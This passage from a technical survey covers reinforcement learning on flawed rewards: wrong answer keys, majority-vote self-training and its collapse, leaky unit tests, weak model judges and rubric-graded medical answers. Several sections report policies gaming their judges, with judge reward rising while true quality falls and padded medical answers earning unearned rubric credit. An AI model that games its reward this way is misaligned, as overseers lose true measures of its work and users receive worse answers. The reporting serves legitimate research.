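The missing recheck is a weakness because Rahman and colleagues treated an answer as wrong if their checker gave it no reward, so a valid alternative or an unusual format could have entered the key as an error. In the key that Zhu and Kang inspected, 16.4% of the entries marked wrong were right. If the same proportion applied here, a key described as 70% wrong would be about 59% wrong. That would make Qwen's tolerance less impressive but would not fully explain it, and Llama still struggled on mathematics with entries made by the same procedure.

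Which wrong answer the key stores may matter more. Suppose a model gets a question right 12 times in 16, and its most common mistake appears once. Rahman and colleagues' method could store that mistake, but a group of eight rollouts would contain it only about 40% of the time. In Zhu and Kang's key, each wrong entry had been the model's most common answer before training, so it usually appeared in many rollouts. Those entries also violated the assumption in Yang and colleagues' theorem that the right answer is initially more common than the stored wrong one. Both keys contained active errors, but Zhu and Kang's were probably more active. Zhu and Kang also used a higher learning rate and no KL penalty, which let the policy move further towards the errors.

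The tests may also overstate what Qwen learned, since Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH-500 with random rewards alone. Gains with 70% of the key wrong therefore don't prove that the policy learned from the correct 30%. A run with random rewards would have been a useful comparison. This objection is weaker for Qwen's science results, although training can also improve those scores by bringing out existing abilities.

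Yang and colleagues' results at 10% offer a more direct comparison, because both runs had 720 correctly keyed questions and 80 wrong entries. The policy averaged 44.5% when the wrong entries were inactive and 38.2% when they were active. A single pair of runs can't establish the exact size of the effect, but the 6.3-point gap suggests that even a small number of active errors can do harm.

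## The policy's own majority vote as the answer key

Online Label Refinement used majority votes to replace some entries in an existing answer key. A developer with no key can use votes for every question. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called this test-time reinforcement learning in *TTRL*, because they trained models on a test's questions without using its answers.

Each time a question comes up, the policy answers it 64 times. A program extracts the final answers and stores the most common one as the key, even if it accounts for far less than half of the responses. GRPO then trains on 32 of the responses, giving a reward of 1 to each one that matches the key. Because the vote is repeated each time the question comes up, the key changes along with the policy.

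### Gains without any true answers

Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each test, then scored it on the same questions:

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 4.6% | 10.0% |
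| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 0.8% | 0.0% |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on its own majority votes did almost as well as a copy trained on the true answers. But in Shao and colleagues' experiments, the same model gained more than 20 points on that test from random rewards, so its improvement is weak evidence of the votes' quality. Llama's 15-point gain is better evidence, since random rewards mostly did little for Llama models.

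Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish an answer. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions right, a lower share than at each of the next three levels of difficulty. Its responses to those easy questions averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on them, it got 71.2% right and averaged 624 tokens per response. On the hardest level, accuracy rose by only 16.8 points.

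### Wrong labels and right rewards

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, its majority vote was right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues call these figures label accuracy and reward accuracy.

The two can differ because a wrong response gets the correct reward of 0 as long as it doesn't match the wrong key. Suppose that the majority is wrong in two groups of 16 rollouts. In one group the wrong answers are scattered, and in the other many of them agree:

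| | Scattered | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with the wrong majority answer (reward 1) | 2 | 6 |
| Rollouts with the correct answer (reward 0) | 1 | 5 |
| Rollouts with other wrong answers (reward 0) | 13 | 5 |
| Rewards that are right | 13 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Advantage of each majority rollout | +2.65 | +1.29 |
| Advantage of each correct rollout | −0.38 | −0.77 |

The policy's answers on AIME 2024 were spread out like those in the scattered group, with the most common answer making up only 16.6% of responses on average. Every reward is right when the vote is right, so for 92% of all rewards to be right, about 87% must have been right on the questions where the vote was wrong. The wrong rewards on those questions went to rollouts that gave either the winning answer or the correct one, which together made up only about 13% of the rollouts.

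Rewards can be highly accurate and still teach the policy nothing. A checker that rejected everything would get 15 of 16 rewards right in the scattered group, and about 87% right on AIME 2024, where the policy started at 12.9%. The few errors also do disproportionate harm. In both groups every correct rollout goes unrewarded, so the false-negative rate is 1, J is negative (−0.13 in the scattered group and −0.55 in the clustered one), and training pushes the policy towards the wrong answer.

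In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the rewards throughout a run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 questions. Reward accuracy began at 94.7% and ended at 94.2%, but by then 82% of the errors were false positives, which reinforce wrong answers. Accuracy was much lower in some other runs, such as 61% with Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024.

### Learning to agree with itself

The policy is its own labeller here, so learning to imitate the labeller means giving the answers it already gives most often more consistently. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed majority voting together with other rewards computed from a model's own outputs, such as its confidence. They conclude that all of these rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution of answers. This helps if the model's most common answers tend to be right and does harm if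 they tend to be wrong.

As a simplified example of sharpening, suppose that each round of training on the clustered group multiplies the odds of the winning answer by 1.5 while the other answers keep their relative proportions. The winner starts at 37.5% of responses and the correct answer at 31%. After five rounds they are at 82% and 9%, and after ten they are at 97% and 1.4%. At that point, 63% of groups of 16 contain only the winning answer. All the advantages in those groups are zero, so nothing in the training on that question reverses this shift.

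If the winning answer had been right, the same ten rounds would have raised accuracy from 37.5% to 97%. Accuracy can therefore rise sharply even if the policy solves only questions it could already solve some of the time. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 rose from 52.9% to 89.1%, but they classified only 0.4% of the questions as newly learned.

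Some policies become more accurate than the original policy's majority vote, which could not happen if training only sharpened the answers to each question separately. On AMC questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy after training was over 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training. Training on one question must have changed the answers to others, as it did when Yang and colleagues' policy found right answers to questions with wrong keys. The policy may have gained mathematical skill, or it may only have learned to finish its solutions more often.

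### From a wrong consensus to collapse

With a majority-vote key, the confirmation bias loop that Zhu and Kang described can turn a modest error into a collapse, because rewarding a wrong majority answer makes it more likely to win the next vote. The training reward rises throughout because it measures agreement with the majority answer.

Reward accuracy falls as the policy's wrong answers become clustered rather than scattered. In one majority-vote run that Gupta and Joshi describe, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. In another, the share of correct rollouts fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

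*When Self-Belief Misleads* tested whether wrong majority votes caused the collapse. In its runs with three Qwen3 models, vote accuracy was already falling before the models declined rapidly. Training stayed stable when the researchers removed the questions with wrong votes from the updates. This filtering requires the true answers, so it helps diagnose the collapse but is not a remedy. It shows that reinforcement learning on the correct votes was not enough to cause the collapse.

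He and colleagues report that how long a run lasts before collapsing depends mainly on the starting model, and less on engineering choices such as the exact form of the reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, even the most stable settings in that study collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps with training sets of ordinary size. He and colleagues found small sets much safer, even when all the model's initial majority answers were wrong, and they recommend majority-vote rewards for adapting a model to a small, specialised set of questions.

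Training on a small set can still fail, however. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. Almost none of the majority votes were right at any point. The share of rollouts giving the winning answer still rose towards 100%, while accuracy, which was only 0.8% at the start, fell to zero. The growing agreement would have looked like progress to anyone without the correct answers.

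The same researchers ran majority-vote training on 30 combinations of model and test, and three runs collapsed before the end. Others finished but did badly. On 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, the same small model's score fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. These results come from the end of training. Reporting the best score from each run can hide such a decline, and a developer without true answers could not have known when a run was at its best.

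### Questions lost while the average rises

A policy can lose right answers even in a run that looks successful. Lin and colleagues followed individual questions through training and compared how often the policy answered each one correctly at the start and at the end. On MATH-500 they found:

| Model | Questions that got worse | Questions newly learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% |
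| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Across the three models and two tests, performance got worse on 21.6% of questions, and 0.7% were newly learned. Llama's score on MATH-500 still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because the policy became more consistent on questions it already tended to get right.

Lin and colleagues describe the damaged questions as having gone from correct to incorrect, but if Llama had lost all 53.8% of them completely, it could have scored at most 46.2%. Unless its 52.1% score comes from an earlier point in training, the model must have only become less reliable on many of these questions. Wang and colleagues used the same model and test, but a different training method and a different measure of loss. Their trained policy still solved about 90% of the questions that the original majority vote got right. Both papers found losses, but the size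 of the losses depends heavily on how they are defined.

Among the questions that Llama got worse at or never solved, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes at first and almost none by the last third of training. The low final figure is expected, because Lin and colleagues selected these questions by how they ended. The high initial figure is more informative, because it means that the correct answer often started with a majority and later lost it.

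They propose the flip rate, the share of questions whose winning answer changes from one step to the next, as a warning sign that requires no true answers. In their runs it rose early, while several answers were still competing, and then fell before accuracy visibly dropped. But the flip rate also falls when a policy settles on the right answer, so a developer can't tell from a low value whether the policy has settled on right answers or wrong ones.

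### A wrong favourite or an unlucky vote

As with Online Label Refinement, a larger vote helps only when the right answer is already the policy's most common one. Wang and colleagues quantify this by separating two causes of a wrong vote. The policy's most common answer over unlimited samples, called the mode, may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour another answer.

For a question with two possible answers, let V be the chance that a vote of m rollouts differs from the mode, and let ρ be the policy's chance of answering correctly. The chance that the vote is wrong is then V if the mode is right and 1 − V if the mode is wrong, where

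$$V \le e^{-2m\left(\rho-\frac12\right)^2}$$

If the policy is right 75% of the time, a majority vote over 16 rollouts is wrong at most 13.5% of the time, and a vote over 64 is wrong at most 0.03% of the time. If the policy is right only 25% of the time, the same limits apply to how often the vote is right. The right answer then earns a reward only when it happens to win the vote, and adding rollouts makes that rarer.

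Wang and colleagues tried majority votes of 16, 32 and 64 rollouts on AMC questions. With more rollouts per vote, both the labels and the improvement were steadier, as the theory predicts when sampling error is the problem.

It's impossible to tell from the policy's answers alone which problem a question has, because a wrong most common answer with 95% agreement looks the same as a right one. Wang and colleagues therefore address only sampling error, by making smaller updates when agreement is weak. Their method matched or beat the best of three alternatives in 24 of the 30 combinations, but it still collapsed on AIME 2025 with two of the five models.

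### Giving no reward when the vote is weak

GRPO makes weak majorities especially influential. The two winning rollouts in the scattered group each have an advantage of +2.65, twice that of the winners in the clustered group. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards the majority answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points.

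This rule would reject both groups of 16. The scattered winner has only 12.5% of the votes, and the clustered one has 37.5% but leads by just 6.25 points. The rule would still reward a strong wrong majority. Shen and colleagues give the example of 32 rollouts in which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and four give other wrong answers. The shared wrong answer passes with 56% of the votes and a 25-point lead.

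Yan and colleagues also penalise answers that are both rare and uncertain, measuring uncertainty by the entropy of the model's predictions as it wrote them. This lets the policy learn something when no answer wins clearly. But when answers are that scattered, the correct one is as rare as most of the wrong ones, so it is penalised too unless the policy was relatively confident when writing it.

With 32 votes per question, the method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five tests from 41.6% under ordinary majority voting to 49.3%. Most of that gain came from one test, Minerva. Ordinary voting peaked there at 14.5% and then got worse, while the new method reached 41.6%. The two methods scored the same on MATH-500. With Qwen2.5-3B, the average rose by only 1.6 points, and the Minerva score fell.

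### Checking the winner with programs and proofs

When the most common answer is wrong, correcting it requires information from outside the vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a language model turns each rollout's calculations into a short Python program and runs it. If the output agrees with the rollout's answer, that rollout counts as several votes.

Suppose that in the clustered group, three of the five correct rollouts pass the check, as does one of the six that gave the wrong majority answer. If passing triples a rollout's vote, the correct answer wins 11 votes to 8. The benefit should be largest on hard questions. The paper reports that the original vote was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, checking raised the final score from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500 and from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024.

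The checks are unreliable. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the responses the checks accepted were right. Using the checks as extra votes still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, but discarding every response that failed a check hurt performance. A program can also confirm the arithmetic in a solution based on a misreading of the question.

A formal proof is a stricter check. Gupta and Joshi describe a method called JURY-RL, which rewards the winning answer only if a program can prove it in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. One model averaged 35.40% on nine tests after this training, compared with 35.56% after training on true answers. Lean guarantees that the proof is valid, but a model first has to translate the question and answer into a formal statement, and it can make mistakes. The method also works only for questions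 that can be stated formally and whose answers can be proved automatically, so it can't be used for the invoices.

### Buying true answers for some questions

A developer might be able to afford true answers for a fraction of the questions. *When Self-Belief Misleads* asks which ones to buy. It measures the value of an answer by how much it would change the update. Write down the advantages of all the rollouts under the voted answer, do the same under the true answer, and take the distance between the two lists. The paper calls this the corrective advantage gap. For a group of 16 it takes these values:

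| Situation | Gap |
|---|---|
| The vote is right | 0 |
| The vote is wrong and no rollout is correct | 4.0 |
| The scattered group (1 correct rollout) | 5.9 |
| The clustered group (5 correct rollouts) | 7.0 |

True answers are most valuable on questions where a large minority of rollouts are correct. Using a true answer there stops training from reinforcing the majority's wrong answer and makes it reinforce the right one. If no rollout is correct, the true answer only stops the wrong one from being reinforced.

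Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so the paper's method, CARE, predicts the gap instead. A small classifier first estimates whether each vote is right, using signals such as the spread of answers, the length of the responses and the model's internal activations. CARE keeps the votes that look most reliable. A second classifier predicts the gap for the other questions, and CARE obtains true answers for those with the largest predicted gaps. It drops the remaining questions from the update.

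The researchers trained three Qwen3 models and allowed each method to buy answers for 20% of the questions. These are the average scores on six other mathematics tests:

| Source of the key | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, plus true answers for random questions | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Votes, plus true answers where the actual gap was largest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
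| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for every question | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Training still collapsed when true answers were added for random questions or for those where the policy seemed least certain. CARE's runs stayed stable, and with the largest model CARE scored within a point of training on all the true answers.

Targeting was only part of the reason. CARE also discards doubtful votes, whereas the methods in the second and third rows train on every vote they don't replace. The other methods all did better when trained on the purchased answers alone. So the damage came from the 80% of questions that still used votes, and a developer with a few true answers may do better to train on only those than to add unfiltered votes. Choosing which answers to buy still seems to help. Buying answers where the gap was largest beat random buying with the two larger models, though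 not with the smallest, and CARE got worse when it bought answers at random.

Shen and colleagues train a language model to judge solutions, using a separate set of questions with true answers. The training gives extra weight to majority answers that are wrong and minority answers that are correct. They then freeze the judge and train the policy on new questions. The judge checks the policy's most common answer and, if it rejects that, the second most common. If it rejects both, the policy gets no reward.

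On 92,160 responses to MATH-500 questions, the judge reduced the number of wrong rewards from 5,100 to 3,365. It removed 73% of the false positives but added some false negatives. The policy's accuracy rose by less than a point, since majority voting had already brought it within 1.3 points of training on true answers. AIME 2024 left more room for improvement. Qwen3-1.7B reached 20.2% with majority votes, 21.5% with a judge of its own size and 24.8% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The test has only 30 questions, but the results suggest that much of the benefit came from using a stronger judge.

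## Unit tests and verdicts produced by weaker models

A majority-vote key takes little compute to produce but repeats the policy's own mistakes. Developers can instead get verdicts from another language model. They often choose a small one, because checking every rollout with a model can take about as much compute as running the policy. For programming tasks, they can have a model write a set of tests once and then run those tests on every program.

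### How a test suite works as an answer key

A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the result with an expected output. An answer key for a mathematics question usually stores one answer, whereas a test suite specifies the output for only a few inputs, so many different programs can pass, including wrong ones.

Suppose the task is to count the vowels in a word, and the tests expect 2 for "hello", 0 for "sky" and 3 for "banana". A program that overlooks capital letters passes all three but returns 2 for "Orange" instead of 3. The tests cover too little to catch this error, but they still give full reward to every correct program, so a policy that already writes correct programs can't get more reward by doing something else.

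Suppose the model writing the tests counts "y" as a vowel, so its test expects 1 for "sky". If a program must pass every test to earn the reward, all correct programs fail, and a program that counts "y" passes. This resembles a wrong entry in the invoice key.

Both problems occur in widely used benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi report that models' pass@k on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, fell by up to 28.9% with 80 times as many tests, and that 11% of the benchmark's reference solutions were wrong. Adding tests doesn't fix such errors if a developer gets the expected outputs by running a faulty reference solution, because the new tests will contain the same mistakes.

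### Training on leaky tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how training with few tests per problem affects a policy. The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems for 400 steps, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and only the extra tests in another five.

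The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the other group. On 292 other problems, where both groups were graded with the extra tests, they scored 0.20 points lower, a difference well within the uncertainty. The true loss is probably below 0.75 points. But both groups had improved by only about 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be a large part of that gain.

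A larger automatic test suite can still be an imperfect answer key. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. The others included correct programs that faulty extra tests rejected, and programs that failed on inputs the task didn't allow. The initial estimate was 68.8%, but it fell as the audit found more defects in the extra tests.

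### Why the leak did not grow

Egashira and colleagues' policies learned to put a trigger word in nearly every response. Here, by contrast, the share of rewarded rollouts whose programs passed only the original tests barely rose, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

GRPO gives the same advantage to a wrong program that passes as to a correct one. If a group contains three correct programs, two wrong ones that pass and three that fail, the five that pass each get +0.77 and the three that fail get −1.29. Training favours only wrong programs when the group contains no correct one, which was the case in 11.9% of the groups in which at least one program passed.

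The mistakes also had little in common. On the problem that produced the most confirmed mistakes, all 55 wrong programs were different. Zhang found no sign of a deliberate trick, and the untrained models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs. The policy seems to have made ordinary mistakes that the tests missed.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a mechanism that could keep such mistakes from spreading. A kind of response that is rewarded on one prompt becomes less likely whenever the checker rejects it on another. Suppose every group of eight programs contains four that are correct, two that overlook capital letters, and two that fail for other reasons. Where the tests miss the capital-letter mistake, six programs pass, and the two with the mistake each get an advantage of +0.58. Where the tests catch it, each gets −1. If every problem has equal influence, the mistake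 becomes more common only when the tests miss it on more than about 63% of problems. Zhang's initial check found leaks on 77 of the 250 training problems, or 31%, and those leaks let through many different mistakes.

Zhang also looked for harm on new problems with the same kind of weakness. On 47 such problems, the policies trained on leaky tests scored 1.6 points lower than the others. In a second model family they scored 1.4 points higher, so there is no consistent evidence that the policies carried the errors over to new problems.

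Two other models trained for longer, 800 steps, showed no growth in the leak, although the test would probably have missed a four-point rise in one of them. All three models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and worked on short problems. A larger policy, or one that could make a more general mistake, might behave differently.

### Tests written by language models

Adding tests can replace false positives with false negatives. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Rajan (2026) of the test suites in software-engineering environments, where a model has to repair a fault in an existing program. Language models wrote new tests to close gaps in the suites, but 61.9% of these tests were defective and rejected the known correct repair.

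Running each new test against a known correct solution would expose this defect, but a developer who uses a model to write tests because no correct solution exists can't do this.

Gupta and Joshi found audits of such environments but no studies that trained a policy in them, so it is uncertain how these tests affect training. As with wrong entries in an answer key, the harm probably depends on how often the policy makes the mistake that the test rewards, such as a plausible misreading of the task.

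### Telling a slow learner from one that pleases the judge

Instead of writing tests, a model can judge each response directly. A policy that does badly after being trained with a weak judge may have learned less about the task, or it may have learned to produce what the judge likes. To distinguish the two, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes grading the policy's responses every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and tracking the gap between their scores. A judge that is too generous by a constant amount can't make the gap grow, because it raises all its scores equally.

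Random errors can't make the gap grow while a policy improves, either. If the policy is right with probability p, the judge's average reward exceeds the true one by

$$\rho^+ - (\rho^+ + \rho^-)\,p$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, the judge's score is 14 points too high for a policy that is right 20% of the time and 4 points too low for one that is right 80% of the time. If the judge's score keeps rising while the true score stalls or falls, that suggests the policy is learning the judge's mistakes.

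### A small model in place of running the tests

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP. In two of their runs, a language model read each program and predicted whether it would pass the tests. The researchers evaluated the policy on 90 other problems by actually running the programs. The scores are the average share of tests passed, with a small penalty for responses without code:

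| Source of the training verdicts | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The policy started at 0.487. Training with the larger judge produced 93% of the improvement that real tests did, and training with the smaller one produced 53%, before the policy got worse again. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the real test results for a random 40% of groups, the best score still averaged 0.817, so the small judge did more damage than that much random noise.

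In the run with the 4-billion-parameter judge, the judge's reward kept rising while the true score fell. This looks like a policy learning what the judge rewards, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The judge's scores came from the training problems and the true scores from the other 90, and there was only one run with each judge. Some of the early improvement may have come from learning to finish an answer within the length limit, which a policy could learn even from a poor judge.

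Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one had lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of the programs it accepted were correct. Gupta and Joshi cite this study as advice to put precision first, but Plesner and colleagues, who ran it, write that their experiments don't establish such a rule.

A judge's precision depends on the policy it grades as well as on the judge itself. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones. Its precision is 97% when the policy is right 90% of the time, but 76% when the policy is right half the time. The small judge's low precision could therefore partly result from the weak policy it had trained.

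### Judges that compare answers with a correct key

Judging is easier when the judge only has to decide whether a response agrees with a stored answer. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *VerifyBench* to test this ability on 1,000 questions, each with a reference answer, one right response and one wrong one. At least two people checked every label. The researchers then used several judges to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO.

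They report large gains with the two best judges and say that weaker judges may even make the policy worse. Gupta and Joshi put the dividing line between 81% and 92% accuracy:

| Judge | Accuracy | J implied by that accuracy | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.22 | Worse than before training |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | Worse than before training |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | Better |
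| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | Better |

None of these judges had an accuracy between 81% and 92%, so the experiment doesn't locate a threshold. The third column follows from the test's design. With equal numbers of right and wrong responses, accuracy is (1 + J)/2, and a judge that guesses gets 50%.

The result for Qwen3-1.7B is surprising because, if the judge's errors were random, a J of 0.62 should have slowed the policy's progress without reversing it. Either the judge made many more mistakes on this policy's answers than on the test, or its mistakes followed a pattern that the policy could learn. Yan and colleagues didn't track the judges' errors during training, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

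In a second experiment, the model that wrote the solutions was fixed, so it could not adapt to the judge. It wrote 64 solutions to each question, each judge selected the ones it considered correct, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each selection. The solutions selected by gpt-oss-20b again led to better results than those selected by a weaker judge, in this case Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Bad verdicts are therefore harmful even when no policy exploits them.

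Qwen3-4B helped here, although it judged so badly in Plesner and colleagues' experiment, because comparing two mathematical answers is much easier than predicting what a program will do without running it. A model's size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether it is too weak to be a judge. The stored answer also helped. Without it, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the same responses fell from 92.0% to 74.4%, because it had to work out the right answer itself.

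### Rules that reject and models that accept

A program that compares answers by fixed rules tends to reject right answers, which is the opposite of the mistake a language model tends to make. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Huang and colleagues (2025), *From Accuracy to Robustness*, that compared the two. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were right, but the rules accepted only 86% to 93% of right answers. On general science questions, where the same answer can take many forms, they accepted only 35% to 58%.

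Cai and colleagues' measurements on MATH-500, which Gupta and Joshi also cite, show the contrast in error rates:

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

A policy that loses rewards for right answers mostly learns less. In another study from the survey, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were right, and correcting such false rejections raised the policy's final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

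Huang and colleagues got a different result when the judge was a language model fine-tuned to write out its assessment. After about 450 steps, its rewards began to diverge from the true ones because the policy had found responses that the judge wrongly accepted. A judge that only outputs a score didn't have this problem. When they applied the rules first and consulted a model about the answers the rules rejected, results improved by 2.3 points and training took 25.7% longer.

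A more accurate judge may bring little benefit. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a model trained to check answers, was far more accurate than a common rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

The survey includes one direct measurement of how much of a policy's gain in reward depended on wording. Researchers trained the policy against a process reward model, a judge that scores the steps of a solution, and then rephrased the policy's responses without changing their content. The rephrasing erased 43% of the gain.

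### Medical answers graded by rubric

Health questions rarely have a single correct answer, so developers write a rubric of weighted criteria for each question. A language model then decides which criteria a response meets. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

Suppose three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the first requires the response to recommend emergency care and name two warning signs. A response that recommends emergency care but names no signs, and meets only the third criterion, should get 0.2. A lenient judge that also credits the first criterion gives it 0.7.

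In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of a panel of three leading models. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of verdicts and the strong one on 92.1%. When the weak judge erred, it usually gave credit for a criterion that the response didn't meet.

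Every 25 updates, the researchers identified the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. When they repeated the experiment on science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75% with the weak judge and ranged from 19% to 28% with the strong one, with no upward trend.

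These percentages describe only new credits, not the policy's total reward. The share of wrong credits can also rise without any increase in their number. If 39 out of 100 new credits are wrong, and the number of correct ones later falls from 61 to 21 while the number of wrong ones stays at 39, the share rises from 39% to 65%. A policy that had run out of real improvements would produce this pattern.

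On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving to 0.316. The reward from the weak judge rose throughout. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same increase in wrongly awarded credit.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 wrong credits from all four runs by cause:

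| What the judge did | Share |
|---|---|
| Credited a criterion with several parts when the response met only some | 36.0% |
| Treated something unstated as if the response had stated it | 34.6% |
| Accepted a related idea or the right general topic | 29.4% |

*MetaRubric* (2026) also reports the second kind of mistake, which it calls "vacuous credit". The proportions of the different kinds of mistake hardly changed during training and were similar for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes. The policy produced more and more of the incomplete answers that judges tend to accept, and had apparently not discovered one special trick.

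### A better judge with the same rubric

A strong judge can still reward the wrong thing if the rubric leaves out something important. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of questions, even when the strong judge had supplied the training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many of the criteria can be met by mentioning something, so a long answer has more chances to earn credit.

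In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), one judge scored the same medical responses on a rubric and on criteria from physicians. Training had improved the policy's coverage of the rubric's points but lowered its score on the physicians' criteria. Since the judge was the same, the difference must have come from the criteria. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy's answer ran to more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria.

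The paper also reports signs that the policy had learned to satisfy its judge. A judge from the same model family as the training judge sometimes passed answers that an outside judge failed. This happened on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and on nearly half of them afterward.

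## How to audit an answer key and the policy trained on it

An audit of an answer key starts by identifying who or what wrote the answers, because an auditor who shares the labeller's mistakes will miss them. Similarly, a judge from the same model family as the training judge passed medical answers that an outside judge failed.

### A record for each answer

For each item in the key, a developer can record:

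- the source of the question, and any later rewriting of it
- the labeller, including the exact version of a model or script
- the prompt or rule that the labeller followed
- the program or model that extracted the final answer
- every filter the item passed, and which model the filter used
- anyone who checked the item, and whether that person could see the stored answer

This record is easy to keep while the dataset is being built but hard to reconstruct later. If the record for the invoices noted that a script took the largest number on the page, an auditor would know which mistakes to look for.

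Rewriting needs its own entry because it can introduce new mistakes. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system and its dataset, DAPO-Math-17K, which has 17,000 mathematics questions from the web and competition sites. To make the answers easy to check, the developers had a language model rewrite questions so that each answer became a whole number. In their example, the original answer is 11 − 2√6. The rewritten question says the answer has the form k − m√n, where k, m and n are integers, and asks for k + m + n. The key gives 11 + 2 + 6 = 19. But 2√6 equals √24, so k = 11, m = 1 and n = 24 also fit, which gives 36. Most solvers would simplify the root, so this entry probably does little harm. Still, the rewriting reduced the risk of checker errors but added a risk of key errors.

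Such details can disappear when others reuse a dataset. *AIPO* (2026) describes DAPO-Math-17K as the product of manual annotation and conversion to integers, without mentioning a language model. An auditor who read only that description would look for human errors. The dataset is still used to train models, as in *ReDiPPO* (2026).

### Who wrote the answers in six open datasets

Even when people wrote the original answers, a model has often processed them since. For DeepScaleR, the dataset that Shao and colleagues used, Luo, Tan and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro extract the answers to competition questions from official solutions. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same model to select and extract answers from educational websites for WebInstruct-verified.

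Other answers come directly from models. In *DeepMath-103K*, He, Liang and colleagues (2025) took most of their questions from online mathematics forums. They had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solve each question three times, and kept the question only if all three answers matched each other and the source's own answer, if there was one. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes KodCode, a programming dataset for which DeepSeek-R1 wrote both the solutions and the tests.

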